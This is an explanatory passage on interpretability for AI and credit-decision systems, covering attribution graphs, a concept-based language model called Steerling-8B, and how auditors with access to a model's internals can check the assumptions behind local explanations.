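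Some of these tools also explain only one output at a time. An attribution graph, for example, traces how a language model's internal components turned one prompt into an output. Such a trace can reveal more than a list of weights. A trace of the refused applicant's case through the lender's formula would show a multiplication, so a reader could infer that neither missed payments nor a short tenure matters alone. But another prompt may involve other components, so researchers have to test findings from one graph on more prompts before they can describe the whole model.

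Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a language model designed so that people can follow part of its computation. Before it produces an output, the model represents the text partly through recognisable concepts from a library of more than 33,000. The score for each possible output is exactly the sum of the contributions from these concepts and from an unlabelled part of the representation. The developers report that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

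The sum has an advantage over a surrogate because it is part of the model, while a surrogate only imitates the model. But the sum doesn't explain how the network's earlier layers derived the concepts from the text. The concepts behind one answer also don't determine which ones the model will use for the next.

Access to a model's internals can also make ordinary local explanations more useful, because an auditor can check the assumptions they depend on. For example, an auditor can read the depth of a decision tree, and if the tree is shallow, Shapley values and anchors are informative about it. Neural networks are harder to check, but Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a network can still be useful with a limit on how sharply its output can turn. If a lender built such a limit into its system, an auditor with access could confirm it once, and each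 later explanation would then reveal something about people similar to the applicant as well as the applicant herself.
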